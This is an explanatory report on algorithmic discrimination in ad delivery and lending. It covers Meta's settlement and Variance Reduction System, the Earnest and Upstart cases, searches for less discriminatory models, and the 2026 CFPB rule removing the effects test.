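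The algorithm can produce this result without guessing anyone's gender. It looks for whatever separates the people on the list from everyone else. If the list contains only women, users who share many of its members' habits will mostly be women.

This is also why checking features one at a time can fail. In August 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed a defence for companies whose models faced disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. As Sapiezynski and colleagues describe it, a company could defeat a claim by showing that its model predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk, and that no main input was a substitute or "close proxy" for a protected attribute. But 101 facts that are each true of 60% of women and 40% of men can together form a close proxy for gender, even though each is a weak proxy by itself.

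Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, studied when such clues do the most harm. They used seven data sets on subjects such as income, credit risk and reoffending, and trained models to predict outcomes from the unprotected features alone. Before training, they altered the data in three ways:

- They removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group.
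- They introduced *label bias* by changing some of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones.
- They made the proxies stronger by adding a feature that tracked the protected attribute, or weaker by deleting the features that tracked it best, one after another.

The test data was unaltered, so a model that had learned the false outcomes would make visible mistakes. Removing members of the group did less damage than researchers usually assume, and far less than the combination of proxies and label bias.

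This makes sense because a model can copy a bias against a group only if its inputs reveal, at least roughly, who belongs to the group. In Facebook's tool, the source audience served as the label, since it defined the kind of person the advertiser wanted. If an employer asked for people like its current staff, that label partly reflected its past hiring. The behavioural data supplied the proxies for group membership.

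### United States v. Meta

HUD had opened its own case against Facebook in August 2018. That case led the Justice Department to sue the company, by then renamed Meta, in June 2022. According to *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement* and the department's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that Meta had let advertisers target housing ads by protected attributes, that its Lookalike and Special Ad tools were discriminatory, and that its ad delivery algorithms relied partly on protected attributes.

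Ad delivery can skew an audience even if the advertiser's targeting is neutral, because Facebook's system estimates which users will find each ad relevant. Sapiezynski and colleagues showed this with an audience they built from random phone numbers. In that audience, 72% of the people shown an ad for supermarket jobs were women, and 66% of those shown an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were men.

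Meta settled on the day the government sued, and the court approved the agreement on June 27, 2022. Meta denied wrongdoing, and the court did not find that it had broken the law, so the case sets no precedent on whether the tools were illegal. The company paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time, and agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads. It also chose to retire the tool for job and credit ads, as Cormican (2022) announced in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*.

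The settlement required Meta to measure who saw each housing ad and correct the result, rather than find and remove more proxies.

### The Variance Reduction System

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the Variance Reduction System built by Meta's engineers. For each ad, the system compares two groups of users. The *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The *actual audience* is everyone who has seen that particular ad.

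Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) set out the calculation in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*:

1. Find each group's share of all the ad views in the eligible audience over the past 30 days.
2. Find each group's share of the views of this ad.
3. Take the difference between the two shares for each group, ignoring the sign, add up the differences and halve the total.

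The result, called the *variance*, is the share of the ad's views that would have to move between groups to match each group's share of eligible views. If men and women each account for half of the eligible views but men get 40% of the ad's views, the variance is ½(10% + 10%) = 10%.

Users report their own sex, but Meta's database doesn't contain their race. The system estimates it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with their ZIP code. Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and the share of all Black Americans who live in a certain ZIP code is three times the share of all white Americans who do. The method then gives someone with that surname and ZIP code a 75% probability of being Black. Meta counts a person as belonging to a group if the probability is above 50%. Under the 2022 settlement, the system therefore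 uses ZIP codes to estimate race, although the 2019 settlement had barred the Lookalike tool from using them, and they can act as a proxy for race.

If an ad is reaching too few men, the system raises Meta's automatic bids to show it to some users and lowers them for others. A machine-learning module chooses these changes without looking up each user's sex or race. It receives the latest variance figures and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the user, and predicts which change in the bid will reduce the variance. If Meta had erased all information related to sex and race from the embedding, the module could not have told whose bids to raise.

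### Targets and results

The settlement required only a share of housing ads to have a low variance. A joint letter to the court, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023), set the share that had to stay within limits of 10% and 5%, and raised it in three steps during 2023. The consulting firm Guidehouse, an outside reviewer, checked Meta's figures every four months. The table shows the targets for ads with more than 1,000 views and the results from Guidehouse's first and fifth reviews, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and its 2024 report of the same name.

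| Variance limit | First target | Result, January–April 2023 | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in all five reviews. But the limits allow larger disparities than they seem to. If men and women are equally represented among eligible views, a variance of 10% means one sex sees the ad at two-thirds the rate of the other. This would fall short of the four-fifths rule, though that rule applies to hiring, not housing ads. The disparity can be larger for a small group. If Black users account for 12% of eligible views and 7% of an ad's views, the variance can be only 5%, but they see the ad at about 55% of the rate of everyone else.

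The race figures also depend on how Meta makes its estimates. Guidehouse tested the calculation on invented data and found that the results were sensitive to the 50% cut-off, but it considered the cut-off reasonable. Meta also adds random noise to protect users' privacy, and this noise would on average make its record look worse than it was. In the first review's test, the noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and reduced the share of ads within the 5% limit from 54% to 33%.

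Guidehouse used totals supplied by Meta and did not run its own ads. Imana and colleagues ran pairs of campaigns for the same ad, one with the system and one without. They confirmed that the system reduced variance, but it also raised the advertiser's cost per person reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement allowed this because it counted views rather than people and set no minimum for the number of people in any group who should see an ad. Karvonen and Marks's edit to Mistral had a similar drawback, since it closed the racial gap mainly by rejecting more Black applicants.

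The higher cost was avoidable. Imana and colleagues tried an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget, and it reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

The settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026. The two sides could have asked the court to change that date, but no extension had come to light by December 2026, so the settlement appears to have expired on schedule. Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system beyond housing, and according to Imana and colleagues it voluntarily did so for job and credit ads. It is unclear whether the company still runs the system now that no court requires it to. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* shows that Meta's policy still restricted targeting for housing, job and financial ads in July 2026, so some of the older limits outlasted the settlement.

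### Removing inputs and removing inferences

Facebook's experience does not directly test concept erasure, because the company removed fields from the input and its algorithm could still infer the same information from the remaining data. Erasure acts after the model has processed the input, so it can also remove what the model inferred. For example, Karvonen and Marks's edit reduced the gap between applicants from historically Black colleges and other applicants, even though the résumés contained no names.

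In principle, thorough erasure could have fixed the problem the audit found. If all the numbers the tool used had been statistically independent of gender, it would have selected women and men at the same rate, even when the source audience was all women. In Ceccon and colleagues' terms, the label would still have been biased, but the model would have had no proxies through which to reproduce that bias.

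Linear erasure would not have guaranteed similar selection rates across groups. It equalizes the groups' averages, but groups with equal averages can still have very unequal selection rates when a tool picks few people, and the audiences in the audit contained only 1% of the population.

An edit based only on names would probably have done even less, because it can leave differences in jobs, schooling and habits. Facebook's tool reproduced the skew from features like these, and some of them may be legitimate reasons to choose an applicant. The audit's main lesson for an employer that edits its model is therefore that proof the model cannot use a protected attribute directly is not evidence that groups will have similar results. The employer has to measure those results separately.

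To measure how results differ by race and sex, an employer needs to know or estimate those traits for its applicants, as Meta did for its users. Using that information to correct the results can raise separate legal objections, which *Ricci v. DeStefano* and the Justice Department's 2026 opinion address.

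## Student lending: the cohort default rate and the search for fairer models

The disputed input has been easier to identify in lending than at Facebook, where outside researchers could not tell which of many behavioural signals had reproduced the skew in its audiences. Earnest, a student lender, and Upstart, whose model prices consumer loans, both used information about the college an applicant had attended. Both faced complaints that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers.

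### Earnest and the cohort default rate

In July 2025, the student loan lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The text of the settlement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations, which Earnest denied and no court ruled on.

The main variable in dispute was the *cohort default rate*, the share of a college's federal student-loan borrowers who default within about three years of starting to repay. The US Department of Education calculates it for each college. Until September 13, 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans gave every applicant a subscore based on this rate, and the subscore was used in the lending decision and in setting the price.

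The cohort default rate describes how other borrowers from an applicant's college repaid their loans. It can still help predict whether the applicant will repay, because colleges differ in how many students finish and what graduates earn. It also correlates with race. Black and white students tend to go to different colleges, and some causes of default, such as having little family wealth to fall back on, are more common among Black graduates.

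Suppose 1,000 graduates of each of two colleges apply for loans. At the first college, 5% of past borrowers defaulted, and 10% of the applicants are Black. At the second, 15% defaulted, and 60% of the applicants are Black. A lender that marks down everyone from the second college marks down 600 of the 700 Black applicants (86%) and 400 of the 1,300 others (31%). This gap appears even if Black and white graduates of the same college repay equally well.

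The attorney general's office alleged that the subscore penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms. The office considered each use of the variable a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and therefore of the state's consumer protection law. Like the complaint about Duke Power's diploma rule, this claim was about effects, and the office did not allege that Earnest had chosen the variable to exclude anyone.

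The office objected to several other practices. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model without written rules on when to do so, and could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected applicants who were not citizens and had no green card. Earnest also gave some rejected applicants the wrong reason, because the menu staff chose from did not always include the educational variables.

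The office also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact and had designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. That would make the effect of the cohort default rate harder to remove, because a model trained on decisions that penalised certain colleges can learn to penalise their graduates through other inputs, even without the rate. Ceccon and colleagues found that this combination of biased labels and strong proxies did the most harm.

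Under the settlement, Earnest may not use the cohort default rate or a school's rank as an input to any current or future model. It must test its lending models every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also keep each application's inputs, the model's prediction, the price and the borrower's later repayment history. Unlike Meta's settlement, this one sets no numerical target for the difference between groups.

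### Taking out race, then its proxies

The ban on two variables is a rule about inputs, and such rules have done poorly in simulations. In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the legal scholar Talia Gillis used data on mortgage applications to simulate a lender that sets prices by predicted risk of default. Leaving race out of the algorithm hardly changed the gap in prices between groups, because the other inputs carried much of the same information. A gap remained even when Gillis also excluded the variables most closely correlated with race.

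Gillis argues that giving an algorithm access to a protected attribute can reduce disparities. Suppose a short credit history signals risk among white applicants, but among Black applicants it mostly reflects a lack of access to banks. An algorithm that can't distinguish the groups applies the same average penalty to everyone with a short history, so it overestimates the Black applicants' risk. With access to race, it could correct this, but a lender that used race this way would probably face a disparate-treatment claim.

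Despite the simulation's results, removing an input may sometimes help, because a single variable with a large weight, like the one alleged in Earnest's model, may account for much of a gap. But a lender can find out only by comparing its decisions with and without the variable, which is why Gillis wants regulators to test outcomes instead of restricting inputs.

### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart let outsiders run that kind of test. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that borrowers who had attended minority-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar borrowers from other colleges. Upstart disputed the findings. In December Upstart, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

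Upstart had already changed its model to group colleges by their graduates' average income instead of by average admission-test scores, according to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). Upstart also adjusted the incomes for minority-serving colleges, which it defined as those where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group.

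The adjustment compares each college with the average for its own type. If graduates of minority-serving colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000, a minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above average. The model treats it like a college of the other type whose graduates earn $55,000. The adjustment gives the two groups the same average on one variable, which is roughly what LEACE does for a whole activation. But the groups are colleges, so a Black applicant who went to a mostly white college does not benefit.

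The monitor tested for two kinds of discrimination. To test for disparate treatment, it looked for close proxies, which it defined as variables whose predictive value comes solely or largely from their correlation with a protected attribute. It found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. A variable that predicts repayment in its own right can pass this test even if it correlates strongly with race. The test also could not detect proxies the model built internally by combining inputs.

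Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) measured disparate impact in approvals with a selection-rate ratio, the approval rate for Black applicants divided by the rate for non-Hispanic white applicants. The monitor treated a ratio below 0.90 as a warning sign, instead of the usual 0.80. It did not adjust for credit scores or income, because even a legitimate criterion may have a less discriminatory alternative. For prices, it divided the difference between two groups' average interest rates by the standard deviation of all the rates, and set the threshold at 0.30. If the standard deviation were 5 percentage points, a gap of more than 1.5 points would exceed the threshold.

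No price gap exceeded the threshold, but the approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. The model approved Black applicants at a noticeably lower rate even though the monitor had found no close proxy for race in it. Relman Colfax did not regard this as proof of a violation and noted that such gaps are common in credit models, but its method required it to look for a fairer model.

### How a search works

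The search for fairer models relies on the fact that equally accurate models can make mistakes on different people. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 400 in group A and 350 in group B would repay. One model wrongly approves 50 people in group A and wrongly rejects 100 in group B. It approves 90% of group A and 50% of group B, so the ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's is 0.56. In group A, a second model wrongly rejects 50 people and wrongly approves 25. In group B, it wrongly rejects 40 and wrongly approves 35. It approves 75% of group A and 69% of group B, a ratio of 0.92. Each model makes 150 mistakes among the 1,000 applicants, so both are 85% accurate.

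A lender that wants to find the second model can proceed as follows:

1. Decide what the model should predict, how to measure its performance, and how much performance the lender can afford to lose.
2. Train many versions. Engineers can drop some inputs, change the settings that govern training, or draw a different random sample of past borrowers.
3. Run each version on borrowers it did not learn from, and plot its accuracy against its selection-rate ratio.
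4. Discard the versions that are too inaccurate or that create a new disparity for another group, then choose the one with the highest ratio.
5. Test the chosen version on fresh data, because the best of many results is partly luck.

Some invented results show how much depends on the first step:

| Version | Accuracy | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 85.0% | 0.74 |
| Retrained on a new random sample | 85.1% | 0.76 |
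| Without the cohort default rate | 84.8% | 0.83 |
| Without any data on colleges | 83.1% | 0.88 |

A lender that needs a model at least as accurate as its current one can raise the ratio only to 0.76. It can reach 0.83 by removing the cohort default rate from the model, if it accepts 84.5% accuracy.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested a very simple search in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They retrained standard models on random samples of a census data set to predict who earned more than $50,000, and picked the least disparate of up to 100 versions. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the chosen version's gap in selection rates on new data was about one percentage point smaller than the average version's, and its predictions were slightly better. With single decision trees, the gap was 4.5 points smaller. On a smaller German credit data set,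 which already had little disparity, the search made no reliable difference.

These gains are modest, and they came from a search that varied only the sample or the random starting point. A search that also varies the inputs can produce a wider range of models, and the monitor searched this way for an alternative to Upstart's model.

### Two alternatives to Upstart's model

The monitor used an optimisation program to try many combinations of Upstart's input variables, and also tuned the training settings. It measured performance with Upstart's error score, which combines errors in predicting who will default and who will repay early. Two candidate models, which the monitor called Model 2 and Model 4, stood out.

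| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Applicants accepting loan offers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models raised the approval ratio for Black applicants. Model 4 raised it more and brought the ratio for every group the monitor assessed to at least 0.90. Upstart collects a fee on each accepted loan, so it would probably have earned more in fees under either model. The banks and investors that fund the loans would have borne the cost, and they could invest elsewhere. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts repayment perfectly, which it does not.

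The monitor judged that Model 2 would likely have been a viable alternative, but did not recommend adopting it because Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The monitor asked Upstart to apply the same method to future versions. It would not have recommended Model 4 because of the larger error, but it did not rule that model out entirely.

### The dispute over accuracy

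Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and a test for disparate impact before every update. It rejected the monitor's rule for deciding when an alternative is accurate enough, and they never resolved the disagreement.

Because a model's error varies with the data used to test it, the monitor estimated a range, 10 points either way, within which the average error of Upstart's model would fall about 68% of the time. Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it deployed the model, so the monitor reasoned that a fairer model whose average error fell inside the range should also be acceptable. Upstart instead compared two models directly on the same batches of borrowers to test whether one was reliably worse.

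The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a model's errors on five batches are 478, 489, 500, 511 and 522. The average is 500, and the 68% range around it runs from about 492 to 508. An alternative model does worse by five points on every batch, so its average is 505. The monitor's rule would accept the alternative because 505 is within that range, but Upstart's would reject it because it did worse on every batch.

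Upstart's method is better at detecting a real difference. The monitor's range measures noise, which shrinks with more testing. Relman Colfax calculated that the range would have been about 5 points with as many test batches as Upstart uses, though it thought this figure was probably too narrow. The financial cost of a five-point error would have been the same however many batches were tested. Upstart normally adopts a new model if it reliably improves the error score by one point, so it had some reason to consider a loss of 4.8 points important.

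But the monitor had some evidence that the difference, though real, may have been too small to matter. It trained an alternative model whose error was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's on borrowers from the same period as the training data. On loans from early 2019, the alternative's error was only 0.4 points worse, and it beat the baseline on two of five batches. The monitor treated this result cautiously because it had used some later data to choose the alternative's inputs. In a separate test, Model 2 predicted defaults as well as Upstart's existing model.

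Relman Colfax also warned that a lender that accepts no loss in performance would rarely adopt a fairer model, and that its testing could become "window-dressing". Engineers have already tuned the existing model to do as well as possible on the chosen score, so a fairer version will usually score a little worse.

Upstart offered its own method, which trains a second model to detect disparities in the first and give feedback that reduces them. Upstart said the method could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not verify this. Citing the method's cost, Upstart planned to use it for disparities mainly when a group's ratio fell below 0.80.

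### What counts as an adequate alternative

Neither side could point to a clear legal rule. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) traces the confusion to the Civil Rights Act of 1991, in which Congress told courts to apply the law on alternative employment practices as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided the Alaskan cannery case. But the law on that day was unclear. Since then, some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective". Federal housing regulators expressly rejected "equally effective" in 2013. Guidance on credit has used both "equally effective" and "approximately equally effective".

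Black and colleagues think the law allows some loss of performance, but their main argument does not depend on that. They argue that equally accurate models with smaller disparities almost always exist, so a company that never looked for one can hardly call its own model necessary. They want courts to require a reasonable search as part of the business-necessity defence, while the company still bears the burden. The company has the data, and its engineers already compare many versions for accuracy, so adding a measure of disparity takes little extra work. In Upstart's case, an outside search took most of two years, even with the company's cooperation.

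This duty is a proposal, not settled law, though it has precedents. Some appeals courts in the 1970s required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed, and under the 1978 guidelines on employee selection, employers should look for alternatives when they validate a test. In lending, the proposal has had less legal support since 2026, when federal regulators removed the effects test from their credit rules.

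Gillis, Meursault and Ustun treated the search for a fairer model as an optimisation problem in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024). They set separate limits on two kinds of error, approving people who will default and rejecting people who would repay. Separate limits suit lenders because a default usually costs them more than a lost customer. A program finds the linear model with the smallest disparity that stays within both limits. Because the program searches exhaustively, it can show that no other linear model within those limits has a smaller disparity on that data set.

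Laufer and colleagues object to any definition of a less discriminatory alternative that depends only on results from existing data. Their counterexample is a rule that approves exactly those past borrowers who repaid, and approves everyone in a later pool of applicants. It has perfect accuracy on the first group and no disparity on the second, but no lender could use it. They would count a model as a less discriminatory alternative only if it is *reasonably projected* to be at least as accurate as the lender's model on new applicants, with significantly less disparity. A court would have to judge what is reasonable, and should be more sceptical if the proposed model is much more complex than the lender's.

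Lending data makes such projections harder because a lender learns whether people repaid only if it approved them. It cannot measure how many good borrowers it turned away, and those are the people a fairer model might approve.

Laufer and colleagues also examined two defences a lender might raise. The first is that accuracy conflicts with equal approval rates. This is true when groups repay at different rates but, as with the bound that Zhao and Gordon proved, the conflict is unavoidable only for models that are already extremely accurate. The second is that finding the least discriminatory model takes too much computing. This is also true in general, but Laufer and colleagues proved that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model that comes very close.

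They disagree with scholars such as Black and colleagues, who suggest that a model a company considered and rejected could be evidence against the company. In the census experiment, the random forest that looked least disparate out of 100 was the least disparate on new data only 30% to 37% of the time. A company that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer than the one it chose.

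### Proving that an alternative exists

An applicant who sues now normally has to produce the alternative model. Few applicants can train a model comparable to a large company's, and companies often treat their models and data as trade secrets. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that takes fewer resources, showing that a better model exists without building it.

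On a plot of prediction error against disparity, the best achievable models form a curve along which disparity falls only if error rises. If the company's model is well above the curve, the company could have reduced disparity without increasing error. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for an upper limit on this curve, based on model size and the amount of training data. An applicant could train as few as seven small models, use them to fit the formula, and extrapolate to a model as large as the company's. The applicant would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the company's model and the amount of data used to train it.

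The formula was checked only on synthetic data, and it covers one measure of error and one of disparity. It may also be insufficient in court, because the Title VII test is whether the employer "refuses to adopt" an alternative, and Black and colleagues report that courts reject merely hypothetical alternatives. An estimated curve would better support a request to see the company's model or to make the company search for alternatives.

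### An edited language model as a candidate

A lender or employer can include an edited language model in the search like any other version. Removing a race direction at different layers, or with different methods, gives several more points on the plot. Whether any of them is a less discriminatory alternative depends on its accuracy and its selection-rate ratio, and passing a paired test doesn't establish either. Karvonen and Marks's résumés and Tripathy and Buckmann's generated mortgage applications had no real outcomes attached, so their experiments can't show where an edited model would fall on the plot.

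Removing a race direction is also a poor way to handle a variable like the cohort default rate. Suppose a language model reads a loan application that gives the rate for the applicant's college as 15%. If engineers found the race direction by swapping names, both copies of each application listed the same college and rate, so the direction needn't contain the rate, and the edited model can go on penalising that college's graduates. Karvonen and Marks's edit worked when colleges signalled race, but it would not necessarily stop a model from using a college to predict default.

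A direction found by comparing real Black and white applicants would include the average difference in cohort default rates, but removing that direction would also alter information about income and debt that the lender may be entitled to use. Dropping the cohort default rate from the application, as Earnest must, is more precise and easier to explain. Even then, a language model may encode a college's reputation from its training data, so the lender would need to compare decisions with and without the college's name.

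### Removing some pathways and keeping others

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, October 2026) presents a method that makes such distinctions explicit. The method separates the routes by which a protected attribute affects an outcome and lets the user remove some and keep others. It works on a statistical model of the population and does not edit activations.

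The main example is an analyst who uses a language model to write profiles of imaginary job applicants. The analyst supplies each person's sex and age, and the model fills in education, employment and salary. Sex can affect salary directly, or indirectly through education and employment. Sex and salary may also be associated because both are related to age. The analyst wants to remove the direct effect but keep differences that arise through education.

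The method has four steps:

1. A language model identifies the relevant concepts in the request and helps to draw a diagram of which ones affect which others.
2. The program estimates those relationships from population data, such as a census survey.
3. For each outcome, the user chooses which effects to remove and lists the variables that count as *business necessity*. Any route from the protected attribute through a listed variable stays.
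4. The program adjusts the population model accordingly and draws the missing details from it, and the language model turns them into text.

The same reasoning could divide a lending approval gap by cause. Suppose Black applicants' approval rate is 12 percentage points lower than white applicants', with 2 points coming from race directly, 4 from income and 6 from the college attended. An edit that only makes names irrelevant would remove the 2 points. Making the model's output fully independent of race would remove all 12. A lender that allows only the part due to income would have a gap of 4 points.

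To remove the college route, a lender could adjust the cohort default rate instead of deleting it. The adjustment would offset race's effect on which college people attend and keep the differences among applicants of the same race. Upstart's adjustment to graduates' incomes is a crude version of this. The lender would probably need to know or estimate each applicant's race, which raises the question of whether the correction is itself discrimination.

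Okanović and colleagues prove their guarantee only under their causal assumptions and only for the case in which the user removes every discriminatory effect. If the diagram omits something that affects both college choice and repayment, the estimated size of the college route may be wrong. Users also can't always permit a variable on its own. If education affects employment, someone who permits the employment route should normally permit education too, because otherwise the data may not be enough to separate the two.

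The software lets the user decide which routes are permissible, but in a disparate-impact case, a lender that claims business necessity for a variable has to support the claim with evidence, and a court decides whether the justification is good enough. Engineers therefore need a legal judgment about each route before they run the method. Massachusetts obtained one by agreement for two of Earnest's variables, but other lenders that use information about colleges still have to make their own and be ready to defend it.

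## The 2026 federal credit rule and the state laws that still test effects

When Massachusetts accused Earnest of violating the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, federal credit rules still contained an "effects test", the lending version of disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes those rules, removed the test in a rule published on April 22, 2026, that took effect on July 21. Under the new rule, the Act forbids only intentional discrimination.

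A lender's duties now depend more on the kind of loan and where the borrower lives. Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, which still covers disparate impact. Some states apply their own effects tests to hiring or lending.

### The effects test from 1977 to 2026

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop discrimination by sex and marital status, and in 1976 extended it to race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and explained in a footnote added in January 1977 that Congress had intended an "effects test" like the one in Griggs.

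The Board based the effects test on committee reports rather than the text of the Act, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which sets out and explains the new rule. In one of those reports, a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", using Griggs as a guide.

The official commentary later described the test in terms close to the three steps under Title VII. A neutral practice that harmed one group much more than others could violate the Act, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well with a practice that had a less unequal effect. Under the commentary, applicants could also challenge neutral factors in a credit-scoring system this way.

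The CFPB deleted these passages and added a statement that the Act does not provide for the effects test. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and barred for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special programs for underserved borrowers.

### The argument from the wording

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. With other statutes, it has looked for words about the consequences of an action:

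- Title VII forbids employers to deprive people of opportunities or "otherwise adversely affect" their status because of race.
- The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home because of race.
- The Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes it illegal to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race.

The CFPB argues that the phrases from Title VII and the Fair Housing Act refer to what happens to a person, while the credit statute refers only to why the lender acted. The best support for this argument comes from two neighbouring clauses in the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a plurality of the Supreme Court found disparate-impact liability in the clause that contains "adversely affect", but not in the one that simply forbids discrimination because of age. The credit statute's wording is more like that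 of the second clause.

Section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, is the biggest problem for the CFPB's position. It forbids businesses to "discriminate against any person" in real-estate transactions because of race, and it doesn't mention effects either. But the Supreme Court held in 2015 that borrowers can bring disparate-impact claims under it.

The CFPB answers that section 805 has an exemption that lets property appraisers consider factors other than race. An appraiser who considers the quality of local schools is not acting because of race, so the exemption would be pointless unless neutral factors could create liability. The credit statute's exemptions instead let lenders ask about age or marital status in certain cases, which might otherwise count as disparate treatment.

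This answer is coherent, but the CFPB acknowledges in a footnote that Congress added the appraiser exemption well after enacting section 805. The exemption is therefore better evidence of what a later Congress assumed than of what the original words meant. Elsewhere in the same document, the CFPB gives little weight to later Congresses' assumptions about the credit statute.

### Objections in the comments

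The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Many opponents pointed out that Congress wrote the statute soon after Griggs and used the phrase "on the basis of", which also appears in the Griggs opinion. The CFPB replied that the opinion uses "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, so the choice of phrase shows little.

A better objection is that courts setting punitive damages under the Act must consider how far the lender's violation was "intentional", which suggests that some violations are not. The CFPB reads this as referring to degrees of intent, from recklessness to malice. That reading is possible, but it requires treating recklessness as a kind of intent.

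Opponents also relied on court decisions. Two federal appeals courts had accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act, and two more had assumed without deciding that such claims were possible. The Supreme Court vacated one of the judgments accepting them, but on other grounds. The CFPB responded that the first two courts had not analysed the statute's wording, and that one of the other two had stressed the absence of any language about effects. Congress had also declined to pass bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination, though legislators can reject a bill for many reasons.

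Some commenters argued that AI lending models make the effects test more important, because intent is hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that neutral policies remain illegal if they are proxies or pretexts for discrimination. It added that disparate-impact liability could discourage the use of AI to expand credit, and that any remaining gap is Congress's choice. This reply doesn't help an applicant whose lender uses a model that learned a proxy in training without anyone choosing it.

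### Two lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two fair-lending consultancies sued the CFPB over the rule in Washington on May 27, 2026. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they argue that the rule contradicts the statute, that the CFPB did not follow the required procedures, and that the rule is invalid because of how the agency's acting director was appointed.

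The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect while the case continued. The two sides have until January 12, 2027 to file their written arguments. The blog Consumer Finance Monitor predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and says the conservative majority there may well side with the CFPB.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29. Rouzer (2026) announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs along with the Legal Defense Fund.

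Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so neither the 1977 interpretation nor the 2026 one will bind either court. The Act protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that stops testing for disparate impact now would therefore probably have a defence under the Act, but not under state law or the Fair Housing Act.

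### Proxies under comment 6(a)-2

The CFPB replaced the old commentary on effects with a new comment, 6(a)-2. Under this comment, the Act covers neutral criteria only if they work as proxies for protected characteristics and the lender "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of those characteristics. A correlation between a criterion and a protected characteristic, however strong, does not meet this test on its own.

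Suppose three lenders use the same model, which lowers the scores of applicants from colleges with high default rates. Each lender approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants.

- Lender A adopted the default rate because it improved predictions, and never checked its effect by race.
- Lender B adopted it for the same reason, later learned that it excluded many Black applicants, and kept it.
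- Lender C adopted it because a manager wanted fewer Black customers.

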